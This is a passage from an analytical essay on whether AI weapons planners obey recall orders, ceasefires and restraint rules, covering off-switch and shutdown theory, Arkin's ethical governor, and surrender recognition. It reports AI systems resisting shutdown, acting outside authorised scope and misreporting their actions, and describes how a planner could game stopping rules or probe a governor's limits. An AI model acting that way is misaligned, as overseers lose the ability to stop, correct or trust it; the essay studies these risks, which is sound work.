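The premise is therefore too strong, but a narrower version holds. If people want the system itself to work out whether the end has been served, they have to give it a sign of success or a penalty for using resources. With a budget or an order to stop, people make that judgement themselves, before or during the mission. Even then, the limit stays fixed only if the system can't change it. If a planner can request more missiles when it runs out, its budget acts only as a penalty. The planner will request more whenever the target's value exceeds the penalty for asking.

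## Whether a stopping rule holds when it conflicts with the objective

A time limit or a recall order works only if the system can't change it or has no reason to. Suppose a planner controls loitering munitions that are searching for a radar, and its score counts radars destroyed. Just after the planner narrows the search to one valley, headquarters recalls the munitions. If the planner obeyed, it would lose the chance to destroy the radar. A stopping rule is stable if it holds in cases like this. A rule can fail to hold in three ways.

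A stopping rule can fail if the planner would score more by keeping a stop order from taking effect. It can also fail over time, if the system had a good reason to accept the rule at first but no longer does, or when conditions change, for example when someone jams the radio link. A rule that holds up in one of these cases may still fail in another. An obedient planner would follow a recall order, but jamming can keep the order from arriving. A timer that the planner's software can't reach would keep running under jamming.

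### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the incentives as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first and can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

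Suppose the planner has found an antenna that is the radar with probability 0.6 and belongs to a civilian airport with probability 0.4. Attacking it is worth +1 to the commander if it is the radar and −2 if it belongs to the airport. The operator knows which it is.

| Choice | If it is the radar (0.6) | If it is the airport (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
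| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human stops only the bad attacks. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the attack could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the general result that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off. The proof depends on the human choosing for a reason. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would reveal nothing about the attack, and the robot would gain by avoiding the shutdown.

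The incentive to wait for the operator disappears when the planner is certain of the attack's value. If it is certain that the attack is worth +1 and the operator wrongly refuses one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 and attacking at once is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a planner that is certain and wrong about the antenna makes the same calculation and attacks without waiting.

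Between these cases, the result depends on how confident the planner is. Suppose the operator errs one time in ten, whether or not the antenna is the radar, and let *p* be the planner's probability that it is. Waiting is then worth 0.9*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), and attacking at once is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is worth more when *p* is below about 0.95. If a recognition model reported 97 percent when it should have reported 80, the planner would attack without waiting for the operator.

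A fixed score has the same effect as certainty about the objective. If the system gets +1 for each radar destroyed, regardless of what the commander would say about it, an operator's refusal can't be evidence that the attack is worth less, and the system loses a chance to score whenever the operator blocks a strike that would have succeeded.

### Where uncertainty stops helping

Designers can't just make a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the facts warrant produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The loss would be large for a headquarters planning system that chooses among thousands of possible strikes.

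Delay can also make it better for the planner to attack without asking. If the antenna is the radar with probability 0.8, attacking at once has an expected value of 0.4, and waiting for an operator who is always right has an expected value of 0.8. But if the radar is on a truck and has more than a 50% chance of driving off before the operator answers, attacking at once has the higher expected value.

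The planner may also have information that the operator lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about the objective only from the human at the switch, and that a robot with other sources might have reason to stay on, consult them and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives both the human and the robot private information and finds that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. A planner that has radio intercepts the operator has never seen is in roughly the same position as this robot.

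*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the objection that matters most for military objectives. It describes a system that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. The system will study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. A military planning system could likewise be uncertain which targets weaken the enemy most and have no doubt that weakening the enemy is the goal. It would accept correction about a target, but it would have no reason to comply if the government decided to make peace and ordered it to stop.

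### Paying a system to shut down

Soares and colleagues ask whether one could write an objective that makes a system accept shutdown without relying on its doubts. They want a combined objective that meets five conditions:

- The system shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
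- Any other system it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal objective.

A system that gets its normal score while it runs and a separate score for shutting down when told to can have an incentive to interfere with the order. Suppose the planner expects to score 10 if it carries on, there is a 30 percent chance of a recall, and it can spend 1 point of its normal score to change that chance. If shutting down scores 0, leaving the chance alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, while spending the point to cut it to 10 percent is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the planner makes a recall less likely. If shutting down scores 20, leaving the chance alone is worth 13, while spending the point to raise it to 90 percent is worth 18.9, so the planner makes a recall more likely. Soares and colleagues point out that such a system might do deliberate harm so that people would shut it down,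 which is a particularly bad incentive to give an armed system.

Only a shutdown score of 10 removes both incentives, and that score won't stay correct. If the planner finds a second radar, continuing may be worth 15 points, and a recall would again leave it 5 points worse off.

Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a system that receives the shutdown command gets its shutdown score plus a correction

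*f* = E[normal score | no shutdown] − E[shutdown score | shutdown]

where E means the system's expectation, given what it has done so far. The correction pays the system exactly what it expected to earn by carrying on, so it will not give up even a hundredth of a point to change the chance of a recall.

The correction is only a partial solution because it gives a system no incentive to make sure that a shutdown works. Soares and colleagues describe a system that writes software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machines halt on command. It would leave this feature out if including it were even slightly inconvenient, because the correction makes up for any score it would lose in a shutdown where the machines kept running. Similarly, the planner would omit the recall function from its munitions if that let it launch them a second sooner.

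The other failure arises because, before any shutdown, the system acts as if the button will never be pressed. It can therefore appear to improve its prospects by arranging for the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. In an example with a coin, heads is worth 10 and tails 0, which gives an expected score of 5. If the system arranges for a shutdown whenever the coin lands tails, every case without a shutdown is a case of heads, so its expected score rises to 10 even though the odds of heads have not changed. Similarly, a planner with this objective would gain by making sure that a recall followed every failed search.

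Soares and colleagues also reject the simpler remedy of penalizing interference, because it leaves the system to search for whatever the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element.

Even a system whose only objective is to obey needs a specification of what shutting down involves. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system halfway through constructing a building should immediately drop the controls of its cranes. *Human Control* (2023) makes a related distinction in its model between a system's decision to obey and whether it and any subagents have actually shut down. For example, if a planner obeys by ceasing to communicate while six munitions are still in flight, the attack continues.

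### No preference about running time

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on a numerical score. He wants to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves, under conditions that look harmless, that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and that agents discriminating enough to be useful will usually have a preference one way or the other.

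His third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid being shut down. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown tonight that would prevent tomorrow's discoveries. This is awkward for military planners, because they want an agent patient enough to hold its missiles for a better shot later.

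Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but sees two ways this could fail. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training. Or its aversion might be general but too weak to act as a fixed limit, so that the agent would still interfere when it stood to gain enough.

His own proposal is to remove the preference by designing the agent to have preferences only between runs of equal length. It prefers a two-hour mission that destroys two radars to a two-hour mission that destroys one, but has no preference between a two-hour mission and a five-hour mission. This differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the two missions, adding another radar to the longer one would make the agent prefer it, but this agent would still have no preference.

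*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues that trained agents towards this pattern. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could step on a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward encouraged them to choose at random between long and short runs and to collect as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

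Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while an agent that picks a length at random averages about 50. The gap has no upper limit, because the long run can contain any number of coins.

For a weapon, this drawback seems acceptable, since a commander who wants a five-hour mission can order one. I worry more about the randomness. In the grid, an agent with no preference still delays its own shutdown about half the time because a button lets it, and nobody would accept a munition with an even chance of flying past its deadline. The training removes the agent's reason to seek more time, but something else has to make it stop when told.

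Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends a more radical design in which the system's goal is to be shut down, and argues that this design can overcome the objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), agents like this are fairly safe but impractical, because they switch themselves off instead of doing any work.

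Thorstad also thinks the problem is easier than it looks, because Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down can change what an agent expects to happen if it carries on, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a fair criticism of the general argument that advanced AI will resist shutdown, but it is weaker for a system with a purely instrumental objective, which by definition gives people's wishes no weight of their own. A planner built on a language model might still comply, but because of its wider training rather than its mission.

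### Keeping a promised ceasefire

Suppose two sides agree to stop firing from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that both can evacuate their wounded. The evacuation is worth 10 to the planner's side. By 3 p.m. that side's last ambulance is safe, so it already has everything it wanted from the agreement. An enemy column is now standing in the open, and striking it would be worth 3.

A planner that compares its options again at three o'clock will strike. If the enemy can predict this, there will be no ceasefire, and the planner's side will get 0 instead of 10. Each choice looks right when the planner makes it, but the series of choices turns out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem.

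The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a pure case in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink. But tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Mele explains in *Intentions Reasons and Beliefs* that the billionaire also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a contract that would punish you for not drinking.

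Kavka had earlier found a similar puzzle in nuclear strategy. His *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* discusses a defender whose intention to retaliate may prevent an attack without harming anyone, although retaliating would be wrong. For deterrence to work, the intention to strike must be believable even though striking would no longer help. A ceasefire likewise depends on a believable intention to hold fire, even when firing would help.

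*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. It names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the main dissenters. McClennen defends resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan as a whole and then carries it out because it is the plan, even at a step where a fresh comparison would favour something else. He argues that this is rational because resolute agents do better by their own standards. In the ceasefire case, they get 10 instead of the 0 that other agents get.

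*On the Rationalist* (2009) defends the related view that tonight you have only two options, to intend to do what is best for you tomorrow afternoon or to intend not to, and that you should choose whichever leads to the better result overall. The usual reply is that this shows why being resolute would be good, but gives you no reason to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both Gauthier and McClennen on this step from rationally forming an intention to rationally acting on it.

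An agent that values promises only as a means has one ordinary reason to keep them, which is that it may need to make another. If there is a 50 percent chance of a later ceasefire worth 10, and breaking the current one would rule it out, then striking a column worth 3 means losing an expected 5, and the planner holds its fire. But this reason weakens as the war nears its end and disappears at the last ceasefire. It is also too weak if the column is worth 6, since that exceeds the expected loss of 5.

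Engineers aren't bound by the billionaire's rules. They can write software that blocks all firing until six in the evening, which for a machine is much like hiring the hypnotist. The planner then keeps the promise at three o'clock, however much it would score by attacking the column. So a system can be resolute if its makers prevent its later comparisons from changing the plan. McClennen hoped that practical reason alone could produce the same result. Even if he is right about people, a planner that maximises its expected score from each moment on doesn't reason that way, so its makers have to build in the resolve.

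### Does a rational system protect its goal?

Recalls and ceasefires require a system to stop, but headquarters might instead replace its objective. Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal-directed system has an incentive to resist such a change, because it will achieve less of its present goal if it later stops pursuing that goal.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges this step. Suppose a planner's goal is to keep a radar silent until Friday, and on Wednesday an operator offers it a different goal. If the planner accepts, the radar may start transmitting again on Thursday, but by then keeping it silent is no longer the planner's goal. The planner never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, so it has not been irrational in the way the usual argument requires.

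Critics reply that the failure happens on Wednesday, when the planner still has its original goal and knowingly chooses something that will prevent that goal from being achieved. Keeping the goal is one of the means to achieving it. The defence is that a failure that happens only after the agent has lost the goal isn't a failure by that agent's goals.

Whether a system resists a change to its goal depends largely on how it scores the future. Suppose its goal is to keep a radar silent. If it scores the future by that present goal, it will resist a change that would let the radar transmit again. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, it has no objection to the change, but it has an incentive to swap its goal for an easier one, such as keeping silent a radar that is already destroyed. A planner that maximises a fixed score over a whole mission uses its present goal, regardless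 of which method is more rational.

The argument also offers limited reassurance about stopping, because if a rational system may drop the goal of destroying the radar, it may also drop the goal of honouring the ceasefire until six. Southan and colleagues dispute only one of the instrumental goals that writers attribute to advanced AI, so their argument doesn't show that a planner would accept being switched off halfway through its search.

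### Jamming and unfamiliar situations

The drone in the story that attacked its operator gained from silencing the operator only if it worked under a veto rule (fire unless a "no" arrives) rather than an approval rule (fire only if a "yes" arrives). Jamming can have the same effect without an attack on anyone. Suppose the planner that is certain of +1 follows either rule exactly, and its operator refuses one attack in ten.

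| Rule | Link always works | Link works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Veto | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a perfect link, the planner's expected score is the same under both rules. When half the messages are lost, its expected score halves under the approval rule and rises under the veto rule. Even a planner with a fixed score therefore has a reason to keep the link working under an approval rule, but it benefits from jamming under a veto rule. The disadvantage of an approval rule is that an enemy can disable the weapon by jamming the link, so armed forces need standing orders for systems out of contact.

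Jamming may also put a system in a situation it never met in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a formal reason to worry about this. In its model, a trained agent in a new situation can either shut down or move on to other states, some of which it can revisit. The agent may have learned a reward function under which shutting down is best. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a revisitable state produces a second reward function. Under this one, shutting down is no longer best if the agent is patient enough, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. Both functions fit the training equally well, since neither state came up in it. When there are many revisitable states, many such swaps are possible, so the reward functions that favour shutdown are a small minority of those that fit the training.

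Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and the number of other things they could do with the snake hardly matters. Trained models likewise generalise from features like theft and danger, so one that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour an unusual one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to earlier theorems of this type, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

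Thorstad seems right that counting reward functions is a poor way to predict behaviour. But a weapon is likely to meet unfamiliar conditions, some created deliberately by the enemy. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety. For a weapon, that should mean training it on broken and garbled communication links as well as working ones.

### Do current agents keep to their authorised scope?

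In the most thorough shutdown test that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Three of the most capable models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

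Thorstad reads these results as weak evidence of danger because there was only one task, it was harmless, and most of the remaining trouble came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. This is more encouraging for orders written at a headquarters, where somebody can check the wording, than for an order that an officer types in a hurry, since the original instructions had presumably looked clear to the people who wrote them.

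Newer agents have gone beyond what their users authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to act outside its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

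The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it remains difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. This resembles the conflict between patience and shutdown in Thornley's theorem, because a recall order is an obstacle to finishing the task, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work.

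The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack in about 29 percent of runs, compared with about 6 percent for an older OpenAI model. Sometimes the model identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. So misunderstood instructions can't explain all the violations. But OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the exercise as a simulation.

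Stopping an agent can also take longer than noticing that something is wrong. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, meant to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, by which time a loitering munition could have finished its mission.

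None of these agents controlled a weapon. Most, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, were working on software tasks with many tools available. The tests also don't show whether an agent was protecting its score or had simply learned to keep going. They do show that capable agents sometimes continue past a limit stated in words, and that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within one.

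### Which systems work around their rules

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument, that a capable planner works around a rule that lowers its score, doesn't apply to fixed-rule weapons. A mine with a thirty-day timer can't plan a way around the timer, and it has no preferences that could turn it against a promise made on its behalf. If the timer fails, the cause is a fault such as a flat battery or bad workmanship.

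A drone with learned target recognition is also unable to scheme, and a ninety-minute limit holds for it as it does for the mine. But a stopping rule can fail if it depends on the drone recognising something, such as a white flag or an ambulance, because it may look different from the examples in training. Such failures are dangerous, but people can look for them by testing the drone in more varied conditions, without having to wonder whether it follows a rule only when the rule doesn't conflict with its objective.

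A planner will interfere with a stopping rule that conflicts with its objective if it is certain of a fixed score, looks far enough ahead, and can affect whether the rule operates, because interfering scores higher. But a capable planner that is uncertain of an attack's value will wait for an operator who knows more, and one that has no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to run longer. Present language-model agents usually stop when the instruction is clear, but not reliably enough to be trusted with a weapon. In each case, the restraint comes from something people added to the mission objective, since an objective such as "destroy the radar" would not produce it alone.

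## Restraint as a fixed limit and restraint as a price

A planner that obeys every recall order may still destroy a village before anyone thinks to recall it. Unlike a stopping rule, restraint has to work during the mission and at each new target.

Designers can restrain a planner with a price or a fixed limit. Under a price, the planner subtracts a penalty for harm from a strike's score and attacks if the result is still positive. Under a fixed limit, it may not make certain strikes, whatever they would gain. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same target.

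### The same targets under each rule

Suppose the price is 10 points per expected civilian death, and the limit is 5 expected deaths per strike.

| Target | Value | Expected deaths | Score after the price | Under the price | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio mast | 100 | 6 | 40 | Attack | Forbidden |
| Headquarters | 1,000 | 60 | 400 | Attack | Forbidden |
| Parked truck | 1 | 5 | −49 | Hold fire | Allowed |

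The price permits the attack on the headquarters because the gain has grown as fast as the harm. It would permit any number of deaths if the target were valuable enough. The limit rules out attacking either the mast or the headquarters, but it allows the planner to kill five people in an attack on a truck that hardly matters, because the limit doesn't depend on the target's value.

The limit has other gaps. A hundred strikes can each comply with 5 expected deaths and together kill about 500 people. If an attack on a compound would kill 8, the planner may be able to hit each half separately and count 4 deaths for each strike. An expected toll of 5 can also mean a 1 percent chance of killing 500.

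A designer can impose both rules, so that the limit protects the people near the mast and the headquarters and the price protects those near the truck. Even then, nothing caps the total number of deaths. If a hundred strikes are each worth 60 points and each kill 5 people, every strike complies with the limit and still scores 10 points after the price, but together they kill 500 people.

### A budget for the whole campaign

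A limit on total deaths across the campaign closes that gap. If the limit is 50, the planner can make only ten of the hundred strikes, and it gains nothing by splitting one strike into two.

A budget also forces the planner to compare targets with one another. Suppose there are twenty targets, worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200 points, and that striking each one is expected to kill 5 people. At a price of 10 points per death, a strike has to be worth more than 50 points, so the planner attacks fifteen targets and kills about 75 people. With a budget of 50 expected deaths, it attacks the ten most valuable targets. If the staff then double the value of every target because an offensive is coming, the planner attacks eighteen targets under the price and kills about 90 people, but under the budget it still attacks ten and kills about 50.

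As with unused missiles, however, the planner gains nothing from deaths left in the budget, so on the last day it would use them up on targets as minor as parked trucks unless each death also carried a penalty. Someone also has to count the deaths. If the count uses the planner's own forecasts, and those are too low, more people can die than the budget allows. If it uses actual deaths, someone has to find out how many people were in a collapsed building. And if a commander renews the budget every Monday, it limits the deaths per week but not the total.

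Armed forces have used thresholds that send the decision on a strike to someone more senior, who may be harder to persuade. These thresholds are neither prices nor fixed limits, and the strike can still go ahead if approved. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites two American examples from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike estimated to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. The equivalent for a machine is a rule that requires approval only above a certain level of harm.

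### Charging for every side effect

Each of these rules counts civilian deaths, but a strike can do harm that nobody thought to count, such as cutting the power to a water-pumping station. Alignment researchers have therefore tried to penalise side effects in general. A low-impact measure estimates how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and the system maximises

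gain − λ × impact

where λ sets how heavily the impact counts. This is a price on change of any kind, including changes that no designer listed.

The difficulty is to define impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation in 2020. The designer gives the system a set of other goals, which can be random, and the measure is the average change in how well the system could pursue them:

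impact = average of | *Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing) |

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the system could achieve the *i*th goal afterwards. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty avoided damage that their reward didn't cover, such as pushing a box into a corner they could never get it out of.

A planner told to close a bridge would incur a large penalty for blowing it up, since that would spoil many other plans, and a small one for firing warning shots. This penalty produces some restraint without a rule about bridges. But it is based on changes in what the system itself could do. The death of a farmer who tries to cross hardly affects that, so the penalty for killing him could be close to zero.

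The choice of baseline causes another problem. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as an impact. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, suppose a planner destroys an enemy gun that was about to shell a village. The villagers' survival is now a departure from the baseline, and a badly chosen measure would reward the planner for undoing it.

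Military missions are also meant to have large effects. Destroying a radar is supposed to change what hundreds of aircraft can do, and a general measure penalizes that change along with every other effect. If λ is high enough to prevent serious side effects, the system may never attack. If λ is lower, a sufficiently valuable target outweighs the penalty.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for restraint in an armed robot, the "ethical governor", combines fixed limits with something like a price. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a prototype with US Army funding and published it in 2009. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe bounds.

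The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It doesn't choose targets. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor runs a series of checks and lets the attack through only if every one succeeds:

1. People have authorised lethal force, a military need for it exists, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot has identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that people set before the mission.
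3. No prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force.
4. At least one obligation applies, meaning a rule of engagement that requires the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. The software can find a weapon and a release point with an acceptable level of expected damage.

If a check fails, the governor blocks the shot and can report the rule responsible to the operator and the planning software, which may then try something else. The governor holds fire by default and permits an attack only if no rule forbids it and some rule requires it.

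Each prohibition is a short logical formula. For example, the rule for cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules that encode the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. Rules for a single mission are stored in a separate short-term memory.

For the last check, the software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers every release point that would work without breaking a prohibition, uses the weapon's blast radii to estimate deaths and damage to buildings, and keeps the point with the lowest estimate. It then compares this estimate with the damage allowed by the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows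 high damage. If the estimate is too high, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

The prohibitions are fixed limits, because the robot may not bomb a hospital at any level of necessity. The necessity scale works as a coarse price, because it permits more harm when the target is more important. At level 5, the scale gives little protection to people in an apartment building next to the target. The published procedure also accepts the first weapon that passes, so the robot could use a bomb with low expected damage when a missile would have caused none.

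Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in two scenarios on a simulated drone with missiles and 500-pound bombs. The control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted area. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

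These demonstrations show that the software applies its rules correctly when a simulator supplies correct facts. They don't test whether a drone could recognise a funeral, and the designers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The weapon data and the necessity scale were hypothetical.

A capable planner would be a harder test of the governor than the simple control software. When the governor reports which rule blocked an attack, the planner might sensibly wait until the funeral ends. But it could also use the report to search for the rule's limits, such as the exact distance at which a target no longer counts as close to the cemetery.

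Each rule can also be switched on or off, partly so that an operator can override it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) describes a prototype that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission, and discusses the consequences of overrides. According to the technology writer Paul Hyman, Arkin wanted military lawyers to receive a message for review afterwards, hoping this would discourage illegal attacks. Hyman found it unclear whether the US military intended to use the design.

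### Can software judge proportionality?

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could infer whether an attack is proportional, as the law requires. Arkin's prototype supports that conclusion. It estimates blast damage, but people supply the number for military necessity, and the software contains no reason why a level 3 target justifies medium damage.

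One reply is that commanders don't calculate proportionality either. They use rough categories and thresholds, and with the governor they only have to write these down before the mission. That is fair, but a commander can revise the judgement when things change. If someone destroys the bridge a convoy was heading for, the convoy becomes much less important, but the governor still uses the value set before the mission.

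A better reply is that a fixed limit can be stricter than the law. A weapon that fires only when it predicts no civilian harm doesn't have to weigh that harm against military advantage. It will hold fire on some lawful targets, which may be a minor drawback at sea but a serious one in a city. It must still estimate civilian harm, so the main difficulty becomes predicting the harm rather than weighing it.

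*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* also describes model checking, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and use it to prove whether an action could violate a given condition. A proof is stronger evidence than two successful demonstrations, but it covers only what is in the model. If the engineers left out the taxi, the proof can't show whether an action would endanger its passengers.

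### Recognising surrender

A prohibition protects people only when the system detects that it applies. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection to Arkin's governor. The robot has to classify the situation before it can apply any coded rule, and even people find it extremely hard to tell fighters from civilians in wars where the fighters wear no uniforms.

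Surrender may be even harder to recognise, because a soldier who gives up still wears the same uniform and may still have a rifle within reach. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, assumes that robots will be able to tell military from civilian objects in at least some settings, and asks whether they could recognise surrender. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Sparrow points out that this protection also saves lives on the winning side, whose soldiers would otherwise have to keep fighting.

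He expects difficulty with both perception and context. A system might identify a soldier by finding a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it would also have to detect, perhaps through smoke, actions such as dropping the weapon, leaving cover and raising both hands. Because these signals vary with the circumstances, it would have to infer what the person intends.

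The argument about perception is now more dated than the one about intention. Sparrow wrote that reliable real-time recognition from a moving platform was beyond the best vision systems. In the decade since, cheap drone computers have begun to run recognition software. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to small drones, but those drones had pilots who watched the video and could work out what a frightened man waving a shirt meant.

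Suppose a system recognises 95 of every 100 people who surrender and attacks the other five. Its makers can make it more cautious, so that it holds fire whenever someone raises an arm, but enemy soldiers could then raise their arms to stop it from firing and go on fighting. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but that won't deter everyone.

Sparrow considers four remedies and thinks none is likely to succeed entirely. The weapon could need a human controller's permission for each attack, which requires a working radio link. Soldiers could carry beacons that signal surrender, but these would help only soldiers with a working one. Designers could severely restrict the targets or munitions, but a missile aimed at a radar can still kill a crew standing beside it with their hands up. Armed forces could also confine such weapons to particular domains, which would reduce the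 number of mistakes but not solve the problem elsewhere.

How designers phrase a rule determines what the system does when it is uncertain. "Do not fire if the person has surrendered" permits the shot if the sensors miss the surrender, whereas "Fire only if the person is taking part in the fighting" forbids it unless the system can establish that they are. Arkin's governor uses the safer second form for identifying targets, so doubt blocks the attack, but it uses the riskier first form for its prohibitions. If a cemetery is missing from the map, the software finds no landmark nearby and the prohibition doesn't apply. Requiring an operator's approval differs from allowing an operator's veto in the same way.

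### What holds people back

Soldiers sometimes show restraint that no rule requires. In his memoir *Goodbye to All That*, the poet Robert Graves recalls looking through his telescopic sight in the First World War and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. The laws of war allowed the shot and Graves's orders favoured it, but he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

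Pity kept Graves from shooting the German, but it did not stop the sergeant. Other human motives are just as unreliable. Fear of punishment or retaliation restrains soldiers, but fear for their own lives can make them fire at a car that approaches a checkpoint too fast. Honour can make a soldier protect prisoners, or cover up for a friend who has killed one. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

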